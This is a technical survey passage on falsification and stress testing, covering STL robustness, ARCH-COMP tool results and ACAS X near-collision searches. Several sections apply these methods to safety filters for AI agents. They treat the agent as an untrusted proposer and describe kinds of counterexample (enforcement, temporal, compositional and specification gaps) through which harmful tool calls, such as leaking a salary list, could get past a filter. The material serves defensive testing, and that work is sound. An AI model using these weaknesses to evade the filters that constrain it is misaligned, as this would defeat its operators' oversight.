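The program computes the critical time by the same recursion as the robustness. For "and", it takes the critical time of the part with lower robustness. For "always" and "eventually", it finds the worst or best moment in the interval, respectively, then takes the critical time of the inner formula at that moment. This last step matters when one operator contains another. Take G[0,10] F[1,3] (*x* ≥ 0), which requires that at every moment in the first ten seconds, *x* will be at least zero at some point between one and three seconds later. In the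 paper's example, the worst moment for the outer "always" is second 2. From there, "eventually" covers seconds 3 to 5, and *x* is highest at second 3, so the critical time is 3. Lowering *x* slightly at that point reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

The critical time is when the output's margin is smallest, which may be well after the decision that caused it. When a water tank overflows, the critical time is when the water level peaks, but the filter may have wrongly let the valve open three seconds earlier. Tracing a violation back to the inputs responsible is harder than finding the critical time.

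### What makes the search hard

The search goes well if small changes to the input produce small, informative changes in the robustness, but often they don't. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, consider a rule that the car must not exceed 50 in the first ten seconds, must be in first gear at some point in the next ten, and must be in fourth gear at some point in the ten after that. Because the gear can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, a slightly different throttle usually leaves it unchanged, so the robustness stays constant over large regions of the input space. On such a plateau, the standard optimiser CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately, because neighbouring inputs had the same robustness.

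Filters for AI agents are likely to produce plateaus everywhere. An email goes to one recipient or another, with nothing in between.

Formulas that combine quantities of different sizes create another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rule that the speed must be above 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the rule's robustness is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm and a speed of 30, these margins are 1,500 and 10, so the robustness is 1,500. It would not change if the speed fell to 25, because the engine term masks the speed term. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise the first margin to 90,000 and make the masking worse, although the car and the rule are the same. Rescaling every quantity to a common range would help, but Corso and colleagues point out that the ranges may not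 be known in advance.

Ernst and Fejlek show how much masking can hinder a search. They ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting points against a rule about engine speed, with 2,500 simulations per run, and 12 runs found a counterexample. When they added a clause about road speed to the rule with "and", the same counterexample still violated the combined rule, but none of the 50 runs found it. The score of an "and" is the smaller of its clauses' margins. Road-speed margins are in the tens, while engine-speed margins are in the hundreds or thousands, so the score mostly reflected road speed, which was irrelevant to the violation. Joining all of a filter's safety requirements into one long formula risks the same result. Searching for a violation of each requirement separately is safer, though it takes more simulations.

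Simulations can take a long time. According to *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), simulating 24 hours of an industrial satellite's behaviour takes about 84 minutes. At that rate, running the 1,500 simulations the competition allows one after another would take nearly three months.

### Putting the filter in the loop

Corso and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a contest between a fixed system, which includes its controller, and an adversary. The adversary chooses disturbances in the environment, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other cars, to try to make the system fail.

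A test of a safety filter has to treat the controller that proposes actions as part of the adversary rather than part of the system under test, because that controller is untrusted. In the Simplex architecture, for instance, the search replaces the primary controller, while the monitor, the backup controller and the switch stay unchanged.

At each step *t*, the search picks a proposal *p*ₜ and an environment event *e*ₜ. Write *s*ₜ for the true state of the world and *r*ₜ for the state that the filter has on record, which may differ from it. Then

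*a*ₜ = F(*r*ₜ, *p*ₜ), followed by *s*ₜ₊₁ = W(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*ₜ),

and the task is to

minimise ρ(H, trace) over *p*₁, …, *p*_T and *e*₁, …, *e*_T,

where H is the harm specification, an STL formula for what must not happen in the world, and T is the number of steps.

In the hot-water tank example, the harm specification is G (level < 100), so the robustness is 100 minus the highest level reached. A cooperative program that keeps the tank between 40 and 70 litres scores 30. A search for lower scores will favour proposals that let the tank fill and events in which little water flows out. With the correct filter, the score cannot fall below +1 because the level never passes 99. With the faulty filter, whose limit is mistyped as 96 litres instead of 93, the score can reach −2 because the valve opens at 96 litres, has to stay open for three seconds, and lets in six litres while nobody draws any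 water.

The score depends on executed actions because a dangerous proposal does no harm if the filter blocks it. It also covers the actions the filter substitutes, since a badly timed backup manoeuvre can itself cause an accident. The filter has to run inside the loop because each verdict changes the state in which the next proposal arrives. A tester who checks the filter's verdicts on a list of proposals one at a time will miss any failure that takes several steps to build up.

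H must be a statement about harm, written independently of the filter. If H repeated the filter's rule, a filter that perfectly enforced a bad rule would pass the test.

For an AI agent, the proposals are tool calls, and the events include the user's replies, the contents of incoming emails and tool results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a filter that already keeps a suitable trace. It records the inputs and outputs of every tool call, along with information about the tools' state, and checks whether the trace would still meet the specification if the proposed call were added. One of its rules requires the agent to call an authentication tool before certain others. A tester could feed sequences of calls to such a filter in a simulated office without running a language model, so each trial would take little compute.

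Some safety rules let the search measure how close a trace comes to a violation. If no more than $2,000 may leave an office's account in a day, a trace in which $1,900 leaves scores 100, because it is $100 short of the limit. If the rule is that no outsider may receive the salary list, a trace either breaks it or doesn't, so the tester has to invent an intermediate score, such as the number of steps that still separate the list from an outsider. A poorly chosen score can mislead the search.

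The search may propose anything, because the filter's guarantee is supposed to hold for every proposer. But events need limits, or the search will return failures such as the tank overflowing because somebody emptied a bucket into it. The competition sets a permitted range for every input. Corso and colleagues mention work on simulated driving that penalises implausible disturbances, so that the other cars obey traffic laws.

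### Four kinds of counterexample

A counterexample shows that harm can get past the filter. What to repair depends on how it got past. Consider the office assistant whose filter caps payments at $500 each and $2,000 a day:

- An **enforcement error** is a failure of the code to apply its own rule. The programmer types 5,000 for 500, and a payment of $1,500 goes through.
- A **temporal gap** is a failure in which an action is acceptable when checked but leads to a violation later, because of momentum, delay or expiry. The filter confirms that the account can cover a payment due on Friday, the rent goes out on Thursday, and Friday's payment overdraws the account.
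- A **compositional gap** is a failure in which each action, agent or filter is acceptable alone and the combination is not. Two assistants, each behind its own filter, spend $1,500 apiece on a day when the office can afford $2,000.
- A **specification gap**, as in RoboGuard's remaining failures, is harm under a correctly enforced rule that is wrong or incomplete. The assistant shares a confidential file by public link, and no rule mentions links.

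The categories overlap because most temporal and compositional gaps could also be described as specification gaps, where the rule leaves out the future or the other agents. The narrower label is more useful where it fits because it indicates the repair, which is to look further ahead or keep track of more. The remaining specification gaps include rules that use a false reading of the state without checking it.

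A tester can classify a counterexample by replaying it and comparing each verdict with the written rule. Any mismatch is an enforcement error. If every verdict was correct, the tester can remove the other actions and agents from the trace. If the harm then disappears, the gap is compositional. If the harm remains but would not have occurred had the action taken full effect when it was checked, the gap is temporal.

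For AI agents, many counterexamples will probably need more than one step. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a single call rarely reveals a harmful sequence. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a command to a physical device may be dangerous because it runs too soon after the last one.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show how far the first kind can be eliminated without affecting the last. Their filter checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. They proved that for every possible history, the filter's decision matches an independent definition of what the policy means. They then tested five language models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The agents executed at least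 33 forbidden calls without the filter and none with it.

A language-model judge compared the executed calls with the benchmark's full written policy and still found a breach in 5.6% of the filtered episodes, down from 9.7% without the filter. The Lean policy covers only the part of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, so these episodes are the place to look for specification gaps. However, the number of episodes is not a reliable count of gaps, because the judge can overlook evidence that the filter had and, as one of the five models under test, sometimes grades its own output.

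### Fuzzing, adversarial examples and proof

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program repeatedly with generated inputs that may be malformed. A fuzzer aimed at a tool-call filter might leave out the amount of a payment or put a word where a number belongs. Such inputs are good for finding enforcement errors, and LeanGuard guards against them by denying any call whose required evidence is missing or malformed. Falsification mostly uses well-formed inputs and tests whether their consequences over time break a specification. Fuzzers can usually do far more runs, because ordinary programs execute much faster than simulations of physical systems.

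An adversarial example is an input, often a slightly altered picture, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. It concerns one model and one answer, whereas falsification, as Guo and colleagues note, mainly tests whole systems and needs a handwritten specification. For example, if a car's model misreads a picture when the car was stopping anyway, the error may do no harm. A falsification problem would include the misread picture as one of the environment events and count it only if the trace went on to violate the harm specification.

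Formal verification aims to prove that no counterexample exists. It needs a mathematical model of the system, and because it considers every possible behaviour, it is often impractical for large systems. For many systems that mix software with physics, no algorithm can determine in general whether a counterexample exists. Falsification needs only the ability to run the system, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that there are none. The two methods work well together on a filter, which is usually small enough to verify even when its environment is not. Once a proof has ruled out errors in the decision code, as it has for LeanGuard, simulations are more useful for testing sequences that the policy allows.

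## Search methods and their results on shared benchmarks

Falsification tools all run the same loop and differ mainly in how they choose the next input, which can determine whether a tool finds a violation. Random sampling never got the simulated car's speed above 120 within 20 seconds, but GLLMPro, a tool built on a language model, did so in the first simulation of every run. On a task that required breaking a rule about the gaps between five cars, random sampling succeeded in every run and GLLMPro failed in three out of ten.

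### The competition

Both results come from the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which research teams try to make the same simulated machines violate the same requirements. Eight tools entered the falsification category. The machines included the car with an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, a magnet that a neural network holds in the air, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker.

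Each tool made ten runs on each requirement, because most search methods involve chance. A run ended when the tool found a counterexample or after 1,500 simulations. The teams used their own computers, so Khandait and colleagues compare success rates and numbers of simulations, not running times. Teams did not have to attempt every requirement.

The organisers' validator replays each submitted input and checks that it stays within the permitted range, that it violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. In one case it rejected valid inputs because of rounding. The fuel controller's throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, but the export file rounded some values up to exactly 61.2. A log that rounds an amount or a timestamp could cause a valid counterexample to a safety filter to be rejected in the same way.

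The competition has two input formats. In the first, teams choose the shape of the input signals, and many use smooth curves. In the second, each signal must be a series of constant steps of equal length. The format can matter as much as the search method. For example, requirement AT54 requires a car that shifts into fourth gear to stay there for 2.5 seconds. Random sampling found a violation in only three of ten runs with the first format, but in all ten with the second, after 48 simulations on average. Sudden changes of throttle probably make quick gear changes more likely.

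### Following the score

Uniform random sampling draws every number in the input from its permitted range and ignores earlier results. It assumes nothing about the system, so it works well whenever violations are common. If one input in 100 causes a violation, it needs 100 simulations on average to find one. If only one in 100,000 does, a run of 1,500 simulations has about a 1.5% chance of finding one. With step inputs, random sampling found a violation in all ten runs on 15 requirements, more than half of those outside the competition's artificial models. Breaking one of these 15 is therefore not enough to show that a tool's added sophistication helps.

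Simulated annealing keeps one current input and tries a small random change to it. If the robustness falls, the changed input becomes the current one. If the robustness rises by Δ, the search still accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A change that raises the robustness by 2 has a 61% chance of acceptance at T = 4 and a 2% chance at T = 0.5. The search can therefore leave a point where every small change raises the robustness early on, but later it rarely accepts such changes.

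ATheNA uses annealing to optimize the average of the robustness and a second score written by an engineer. For the speed limit, the engineers' score rewarded a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking. This advice was correct, yet ATheNA failed in all ten runs, in both formats. The car breaks the limit only if the throttle is close to full almost throughout, and a search that moves by random steps has trouble getting every throttle value near its maximum at once.

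CMA-ES draws a whole batch of inputs at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by robustness score. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the lowest-scoring inputs and stretches it in the directions that have lowered the score. If the lowest-scoring inputs tend to combine more throttle with less brake, the next batch will contain more such combinations. Like annealing, CMA-ES relies on nearby inputs having similar scores and on lower scores leading towards a violation, so it fails on the plateaus described earlier.

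Bayesian optimisation keeps every score, whereas the previous two methods discard each one after using it once or twice. According to an overview in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), methods of this kind learn a model of the score rather than of the system that produces it. The model predicts the robustness of each untried input, with a margin of uncertainty. A common rule is to simulate next the input with the greatest expected improvement on the best score so far.

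Suppose the lowest robustness so far is 4. The model predicts 3 for input A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 for input B, with a standard deviation of 10. The search tries B because its expected improvement is about 3.5, compared with about 1.1 for A. B's predicted score is higher, but its larger standard deviation gives it a fair chance of scoring far below 4. This method makes good use of slow simulations as long as the score varies smoothly enough for the model to interpolate. Interpolation becomes harder as the number of input variables grows, because the known scores are then spread more thinly.

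The competition's Bayesian entry, ConBO-LS, begins with 100 sampled inputs. It tries to break all of a machine's requirements together, since an input that nearly breaks one may provide information about another. It has to divide 1,500 simulations among all the requirements, so its figures aren't comparable with those of the other tools. It broke the transmission's speed limit in five runs out of ten, after 1,132 simulations on average, many of which it used on the transmission's other requirements.

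### Choosing which part of the rule to attack

ForeSee addresses the masking described earlier, in which an engine margin in the thousands hides a speed margin in the tens. It selects one part of the rule, measures it on its own scale, and treats the other only as true or false, so it never compares revolutions with speeds.

It must still decide which part to select. A formula has the structure of a tree, with "always", "and" or "or" at the branching points and inequalities at the tips. ForeSee explores this tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. At each branching point it takes the branch with the highest value of

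average reward + *c* √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* counts the visits to the branching point, *n* counts the visits to that branch, and *c* is a constant, 0.2 in the competition. The second term favours branches that the search has neglected. After ten visits, a branch with an average reward of 0.5 from eight visits scores 0.65, while one with an average of 0.4 from two visits scores 0.70 and gets the next turn. When the search reaches a tip, CMA-ES tries to break the selected part for ten generations, and the result updates the rewards.

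This helps only if the formula has several parts and the difficulty comes from their scales. The car's speed limit is a single inequality, so ForeSee has no parts to choose between and has to rely on CMA-ES. It succeeded in eight runs out of ten, after 473 simulations on average. The competition's averages leave out failed runs. With the two failures counted at 1,500 simulations each, ForeSee used about 850 simulations per counterexample.

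### Searching a cheap copy of the system

If each simulation takes an hour, it makes sense to build a fast approximation, called a surrogate, search that, and use the real simulator only to check the counterexamples found. Some may be spurious, meaning that they break the rule in the surrogate but not in the real system. Spurious counterexamples are still useful because they show where the surrogate is wrong.

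ARIsTEO runs the real model once and fits a simple surrogate, a formula that predicts the next output as a weighted sum of the last two outputs and two recent inputs. It searches the formula for a violation, using up to 1,500 fast simulations, then tests the result on the real model and refits the formula if the violation does not occur there. The method assumes that such a formula can imitate the system at least near a violation, which is usually true for the line of cars. Another requirement limits a car's speed to 50 in the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. With step inputs, ARIsTEO violated this requirement in four of ten runs, while random sampling did so in all ten and needed about half as many simulations.

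*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal's two surrogates in detail. One is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a predicted robustness. FlexiFal simulates a set of random inputs, builds the tree from the results, and looks for an end point with a negative prediction or, if there is none, the one closest to zero. It then simulates random inputs that meet the conditions leading to that end point, such as a first throttle value above 90 and a brake value below 10. If none is a counterexample, it adds the new results to the data and rebuilds the tree.

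The method also produces a useful, readable description of which regions of the search space are dangerous. But it needs an initial batch of data, and on easy problems collecting that batch takes more simulations than the method saves. For one fuel-control requirement, FlexiFal needed 200 simulations and random sampling needed 25. For a harder one, FlexiFal succeeded in every run after 170 simulations, while random sampling failed in every run. The team chose the size of the initial batch by trial and error, so 170 probably understates the total effort.

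The other surrogate is a neural network that predicts the system's state from the input and the time. This lets FlexiFal use algorithms for finding adversarial examples for neural networks. Training is slow, which is a reason to prefer the decision tree. For the automatic transmission, Kundu and colleagues used ten million data entries and four hours of training. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) adds a second network, trained to turn random noise into inputs that the first network scores as violations. The second network can get stuck when the first mispredicts which inputs have low scores.

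FReaK, which Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, introduced, makes a surrogate that is linear even if the system is not. The trick is to track additional quantities. Suppose *x* halves at every step and *y* increases by *x*². The second rule is not linear in *x*. But if the model also tracks *w* = *x*², then *w* shrinks to a quarter at every step and *y* increases by *w*, so every rule is now linear. FReaK fits a model of the form

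*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *z*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ,

where *z* holds the tracked quantities, *u* is the input, and *A* and *B* are tables of numbers learned from simulations. For most real systems the fit is only approximate.

FReaK solves for the worst case more directly than any other method here. Because its surrogate model is linear, it can compute the set of all states the surrogate could reach. An optimisation solver then finds the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness for the requirement. FReaK runs that trajectory's input on the real simulator and, if the result isn't a counterexample, refits the model and tries again.

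FReaK was the best tool in the 2025 competition on 20 of the 21 requirements with freely shaped inputs that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used for comparison. It broke the speed limit after 4.8 simulations on average. It did less well with inputs that change in steps. For one requirement on the line of cars, its average rose from 177 simulations to 1,350. Another weakness is its solver, which uses variables that must be 0 or 1 to represent choices in the requirement, such as which side of an "or" to break. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. FReaK was not in the 2026 competition.

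### Learning how the system responds

FalCAuN also learns a model, but its model is a finite-state machine. It divides time into steps and allows only a few input values at each. For the transmission, these are a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 and a brake of 0 or 325, chosen every two seconds. That makes six options per step and about 60 million possible input sequences over 20 seconds. To avoid trying them all, FalCAuN learns which input histories appear to leave the system in the same state, and builds the machine from those states. An established technique called model checking can then search every path through the machine for a violation. If the simulator behaves differently from the machine, FalCAuN corrects the machine.

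This method can reuse a machine it learned for one requirement on others. In 2026, it reported a counterexample to the speed limit requirement after 448 simulations. But its coarse steps can miss what happens between them, and it can't handle requirements with very short time limits. The validator also did not confirm some of its results for the line of cars.

Reinforcement learning chooses the input during the simulation, whereas all the methods so far fix the entire input before it starts. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner observes the system's current output, picks the input for the next interval, and receives a reward that reflects how close the system has come to a violation. If a run ends without a violation, the system resets and the learner starts again, keeping what it has learned.

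CRLFal, new in 2026, rewards each step according to how much the system's behaviour at that moment contributes to a violation. This refines the robustness reward, which summarises a whole trace and so makes it hard to tell which step deserves the credit. One neural network chooses the input and another estimates how much reward will follow. With only 100 simulations per run, CRLFal broke 15 of the 16 requirements on the transmission and the line of cars in all ten runs, and the remaining one in eight. There are no reported results for the other machines. The method assumes that what the learner observes is enough to choose a good next input, which may fail if an important part of the system's state is hidden.

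Reinforcement learning resembles how an agent would interact with a safety filter, because the learner can respond to a rejection, whereas an input fixed in advance stays the same.

### Language models as testers

Every method described so far treats the throttle as just a number between 0 and 100. ATheNA comes closest to using the throttle's meaning, but an engineer has to supply it, whereas a language model has already learned what a throttle does.

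GLLMPro prompts a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 in the competition, with the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of the inputs tried so far. The model returns up to eight new candidates. Ordinary code discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and simulates the rest.

LLM-Falsifier, built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, has the language model propose one candidate at a time and gives it more feedback. For each of the last ten attempts, the prompt lists the output at several moments as well as the critical time, when the margin was smallest. On the speed limit, one open model's visible reasoning was "Use high throttle 100, low brake 0." It proposed exactly those inputs before seeing any simulation results, and they broke the limit.

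The method assumes that the names contain clues about cause and effect. It is also slow. With GPT-5 mini, the strongest model in the study, each round on the transmission took about 82 seconds, so the method is mainly useful when simulations take a long time.

### Where the tools succeeded and failed

The table shows results from the 2026 competition with step inputs. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs. A dash means there is no result.

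| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| AT54: car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| CC5: conditional rule on gaps between five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (52) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) |
| AFC33: fuel mixture stays near target at high throttle | 0 | 0 | 10 (1) | – | – |
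| PM: pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | 0 | – | 10 (4.8) |
| SC: condenser pressure stays within a narrow band | – | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others, and the table supports this. GLLMPro was far ahead on AT1 and the pacemaker, where it is easy to guess that pressing the throttle and setting a low heart rate, respectively, will cause trouble. But it was the slowest on AT54 and the least reliable on CC5. ForeSee found nothing on the pacemaker but was the best of these tools on AFC33.

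ForeSee succeeded on AFC33 at the first simulation in every run, before the tree search or CMA-ES had any score to use. Its success must therefore be due to where the search started or how the team set it up. The same is true of GLLMPro's success on AT1, except that there the model inferred the starting point from the problem. A tester can get much of this benefit with little effort by trying the extremes of every input first.

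No tool with a result for the steam condenser found a counterexample in 2026. ATheNA and ConBO-LS also failed to find one. However, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that FReaK, with freely shaped inputs, violated the same requirement in all ten runs, after an average of 45 simulations. Without FReaK, the competition's results would have looked like evidence that the condenser was safe.

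### What names add

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements with freely shaped inputs. They ranked tools by the number of successful runs and then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14, including two ties. On six of those 14, it succeeded at the first simulation in every run. It never succeeded on the steam condenser, on two of the rules about gear changes (AT51 and AT54), or on NNβ, a version of the magnet requirement that is harder to violate.

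The study also includes an experiment that isolates the effect of telling the model what the inputs and scores mean. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, first received only numbered inputs and their scores. On the speed-limit requirement, it succeeded in nine of ten runs and took 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the requirement and the signal names, it succeeded in all ten runs and took 1.4 simulations on average.

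On other requirements, names were not enough. To break the rule that limits speed while the engine turns slowly, the car has to accelerate hard without the engine exceeding 3,000 revolutions per minute, so neither full throttle nor zero throttle works. For the version with a speed limit of 50 in the first eight seconds, GPT-5 nano succeeded in five runs without names and nine with them, but still took about 51 simulations on average. Showing it the output values from its earlier attempts raised the successes to ten and cut the average to 14 simulations, and adding the critical time cut it to 9.

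On CC5, GPT-5 nano did worse with the names. It succeeded in all ten runs without them, after an average of 12 simulations, but in only five runs with them, after an average of 59. The tester controls the throttle and brake of the first car, whereas the rule links the gap behind that car to the gap at the far end of the line, with several delays in between. Knowing what a brake does doesn't suggest an obvious plan, and the model may have committed to a bad one. GPT-5 mini succeeded in every run with the full prompt, so a stronger model can overcome the problem.

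In the comparison with other tools, the researchers stopped LLM-Falsifier after 100 simulations to save money, while the other tools had 1,500. This probably explains some of its failures. With step inputs, GLLMPro found violations of AT51, AT54 and NNβ in every run, but it needed more than 100 simulations on average for AT54 and NNβ. Random sampling was still quicker on the two gear rules. Gear rules produce plateaus, and the word "gear" doesn't indicate which throttle pattern will make the car shift twice within 2.5 seconds.

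However, LLM-Falsifier took its 14 first places against tools from 2025. CRLFal, which came out a year later, needed 4.5 simulations on CC5, compared with 17.1 for LLM-Falsifier. On CC4, another requirement for the line of cars, both had a limit of 100 simulations, and CRLFal succeeded in eight runs and LLM-Falsifier in five. The comparison is rough because CRLFal used step inputs and LLM-Falsifier used smooth input curves, but LLM-Falsifier would probably take fewer first places against the tools of 2026.

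The benchmarks may also overstate language models' ability. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) reports that simple, coarse inputs solve typical falsification problems immediately or after small changes. Full throttle with no brake is one such input. The transmission problem has also been public since 2015, so the models may have read about it in training. The experiment with names can't show whether a model is reasoning about throttles or recognising the problem. A new filter written for one company's office assistant would be a fairer test.

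### Choosing a search for a filter

A language model has an advantage over random sampling against a filter for tool calls because it can use the tools' names and descriptions, and a harmful sequence usually makes sense to someone who reads them. Each call also needs a recipient, a file or an amount, so random sampling would spend nearly all its time on useless combinations, such as emailing a nonexistent file. A language model given the rule that the salary list must not leave the company can start with the tools that read files and the tools that send data.

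But a language model can miss faults that have nothing to do with meaning. For example, nothing in the payment tool's description hints that the filter approves every payment to an account number ending in 7, so a language model might spend all its attempts on clever stories about invoices. Random sampling of account numbers would find the fault after about ten attempts. Such faults are realistic because programmers mistype limits and mishandle unusual characters, and tool descriptions don't mention these mistakes.

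Another reason not to rely on a language model alone is that whoever wrote the filter's rules also thought about what the tools mean, and will have blocked the most obvious misuses. In systems like Progent, a language model writes the rules, so a similar model used for testing may overlook the same things.

The other methods suit particular parts of a filter. Annealing, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation can work on amounts, times and delays, where a small change in the input makes a small change in the score, but the score gives them little guidance in choosing between recipients. FalCAuN's approach looks more promising for tool calls than for cars, because the calls already come in separate steps and a deterministic filter always responds to the same history in the same way. It would work poorly on a rule about the day's total spending, because every possible total is a different state. Reinforcement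 learning suits filters that let the agent try again after a rejection, if the tester can devise a reward for partial progress.

Speed is another reason to mix methods. A simulated office can run far faster than a simulated power plant. If the office handles 100 trials a second, random sampling can complete 8,200 trials in the 82 seconds GPT-5 mini took to make one proposal on the transmission. A tester could therefore start with random sampling and the extremes of every input, then use the language model only on what survives those tests. Given what happened on CC5, hiding the tools' names from the model in some of its runs would be sensible.

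## Searching for the likeliest failure: the aircraft collision-avoidance tests

The falsification competition accepts any permitted input that breaks the rule, however improbable that input would be in use. This is the right standard for testing whether a system can fail at all, but some systems obviously can. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no control software can prevent the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to motivate asking instead how the system is most likely to fail.

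To answer this question, a tester needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. Let *x* be a sequence of disturbances and Pr(*x*) its probability. Falsification is the search for any *x* that leads to a violation. To find the likeliest failure, the tester searches for the *x* with the highest Pr(*x*) among those that do.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likeliest failure sets an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. Their combined probability can still be much higher. If the likeliest failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others at one in ten million each would still add up to one in a thousand. The limit also holds only if the search found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local one.

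### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats the search as a sequential decision problem. At each time step, a search program picks the next disturbance, the simulator advances, and the program receives a reward:

- a constant *R* if the run ends in a failure;
- −*d* if the run ends without one, where *d* is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure;
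- log Pr(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at every other step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance *x*ₜ in the current state *s*ₜ.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is also the most probable.

Suppose gusts of wind push a drone towards a wall, and *R* is zero. In the first run, three gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, make the drone hit the wall, for a score of 3 × log 0.1, or about −6.9. A second run also ends in a crash, but it needs one gust with a probability of 0.001 and two with a probability of 0.9, so it scores −7.1. A third run has three gusts with a probability of 0.9 and misses the wall by 300 centimetres, so it scores −300.3. The search correctly ranks the first run highest, because it is the more likely of the two crashes. However, a run with the same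 gusts as the third that missed by only 2 centimetres would score −2.3 and beat both crashes. *R* therefore has to be large enough that every run that misses the wall scores below every crash, however likely its gusts are.

### What ACAS X tells pilots

Large passenger and cargo aircraft in many countries must carry a collision-avoidance system, which for years was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X, and the standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes during development and reported their findings to the ACAS X team.

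Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue an advisory to the pilot about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The advisories in these versions concern only vertical movement: do not climb, do not descend, or climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, the system can increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. It also sends messages to other equipped aircraft so that two aircraft don't receive advisories to move in the same direction.

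In the simulator, ACAS X behaved like a safety filter, with the pilot as the proposer. The simulated pilots always obeyed its advisories, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one, so ACAS X in effect replaced the vertical part of the pilot's command after a delay. It is not strictly a safety filter, because a real pilot can ignore an advisory.

The failure in these tests was a near mid-air collision, a breach of the separation rule used earlier as an example (500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The miss distance was the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

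The only random element was how the pilots would fly without an advisory. For two-aircraft encounters, its probabilities came from a statistical model fitted to radar records of US airspace. The sensors had no noise and the pilots' delays never varied.

### Steering a simulator by its random seeds

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state is hidden. Most tree searches need to save a program's state and return to it later, which they can't do when the state is hidden. The researchers instead had the search control the simulator's random seeds. A seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, and the same seed always produces the same values. The search chooses one seed for each second of the encounter. To return to an earlier situation, it restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there.

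The search tree branches at each second, with a different seed on each branch. In a situation it has visited before, the search usually follows the branch with the best combination of high past reward and few past visits, as ForeSee does when choosing which part of a rule to attack. Occasionally it adds a new seed instead. It allows about 0.5 × *N*^0.85 seeds in a situation visited *N* times, which is 25 after 100 visits. Without this limit, it would keep trying new seeds and never identify the promising ones. In a new situation, it picks seeds at random until the encounter ends, then uses the total reward to update every branch it followed.

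Nearby seeds give unrelated results, so seed 18 may produce a steep climb where seed 17 produced a gentle turn. Methods such as CMA-ES, which learn from neighbouring inputs, would find no pattern to guide the search.

### The near-collisions

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near-collision in 18. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time, found none. The team also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 simulations for each, and found 25 near-collisions. The three aircraft started at equal angles on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds.

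The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then selected the pilots' behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often ACAS X fails. The search may also have missed possible near-collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, so those can't be counted as safe.

In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. In one, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb, which made sense at the time. During the pilot's five-second reaction delay, that aircraft dropped below the other one. The pilot then climbed as advised, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot's second delay left too little time to avoid a near-collision, which came 36 seconds into the encounter.

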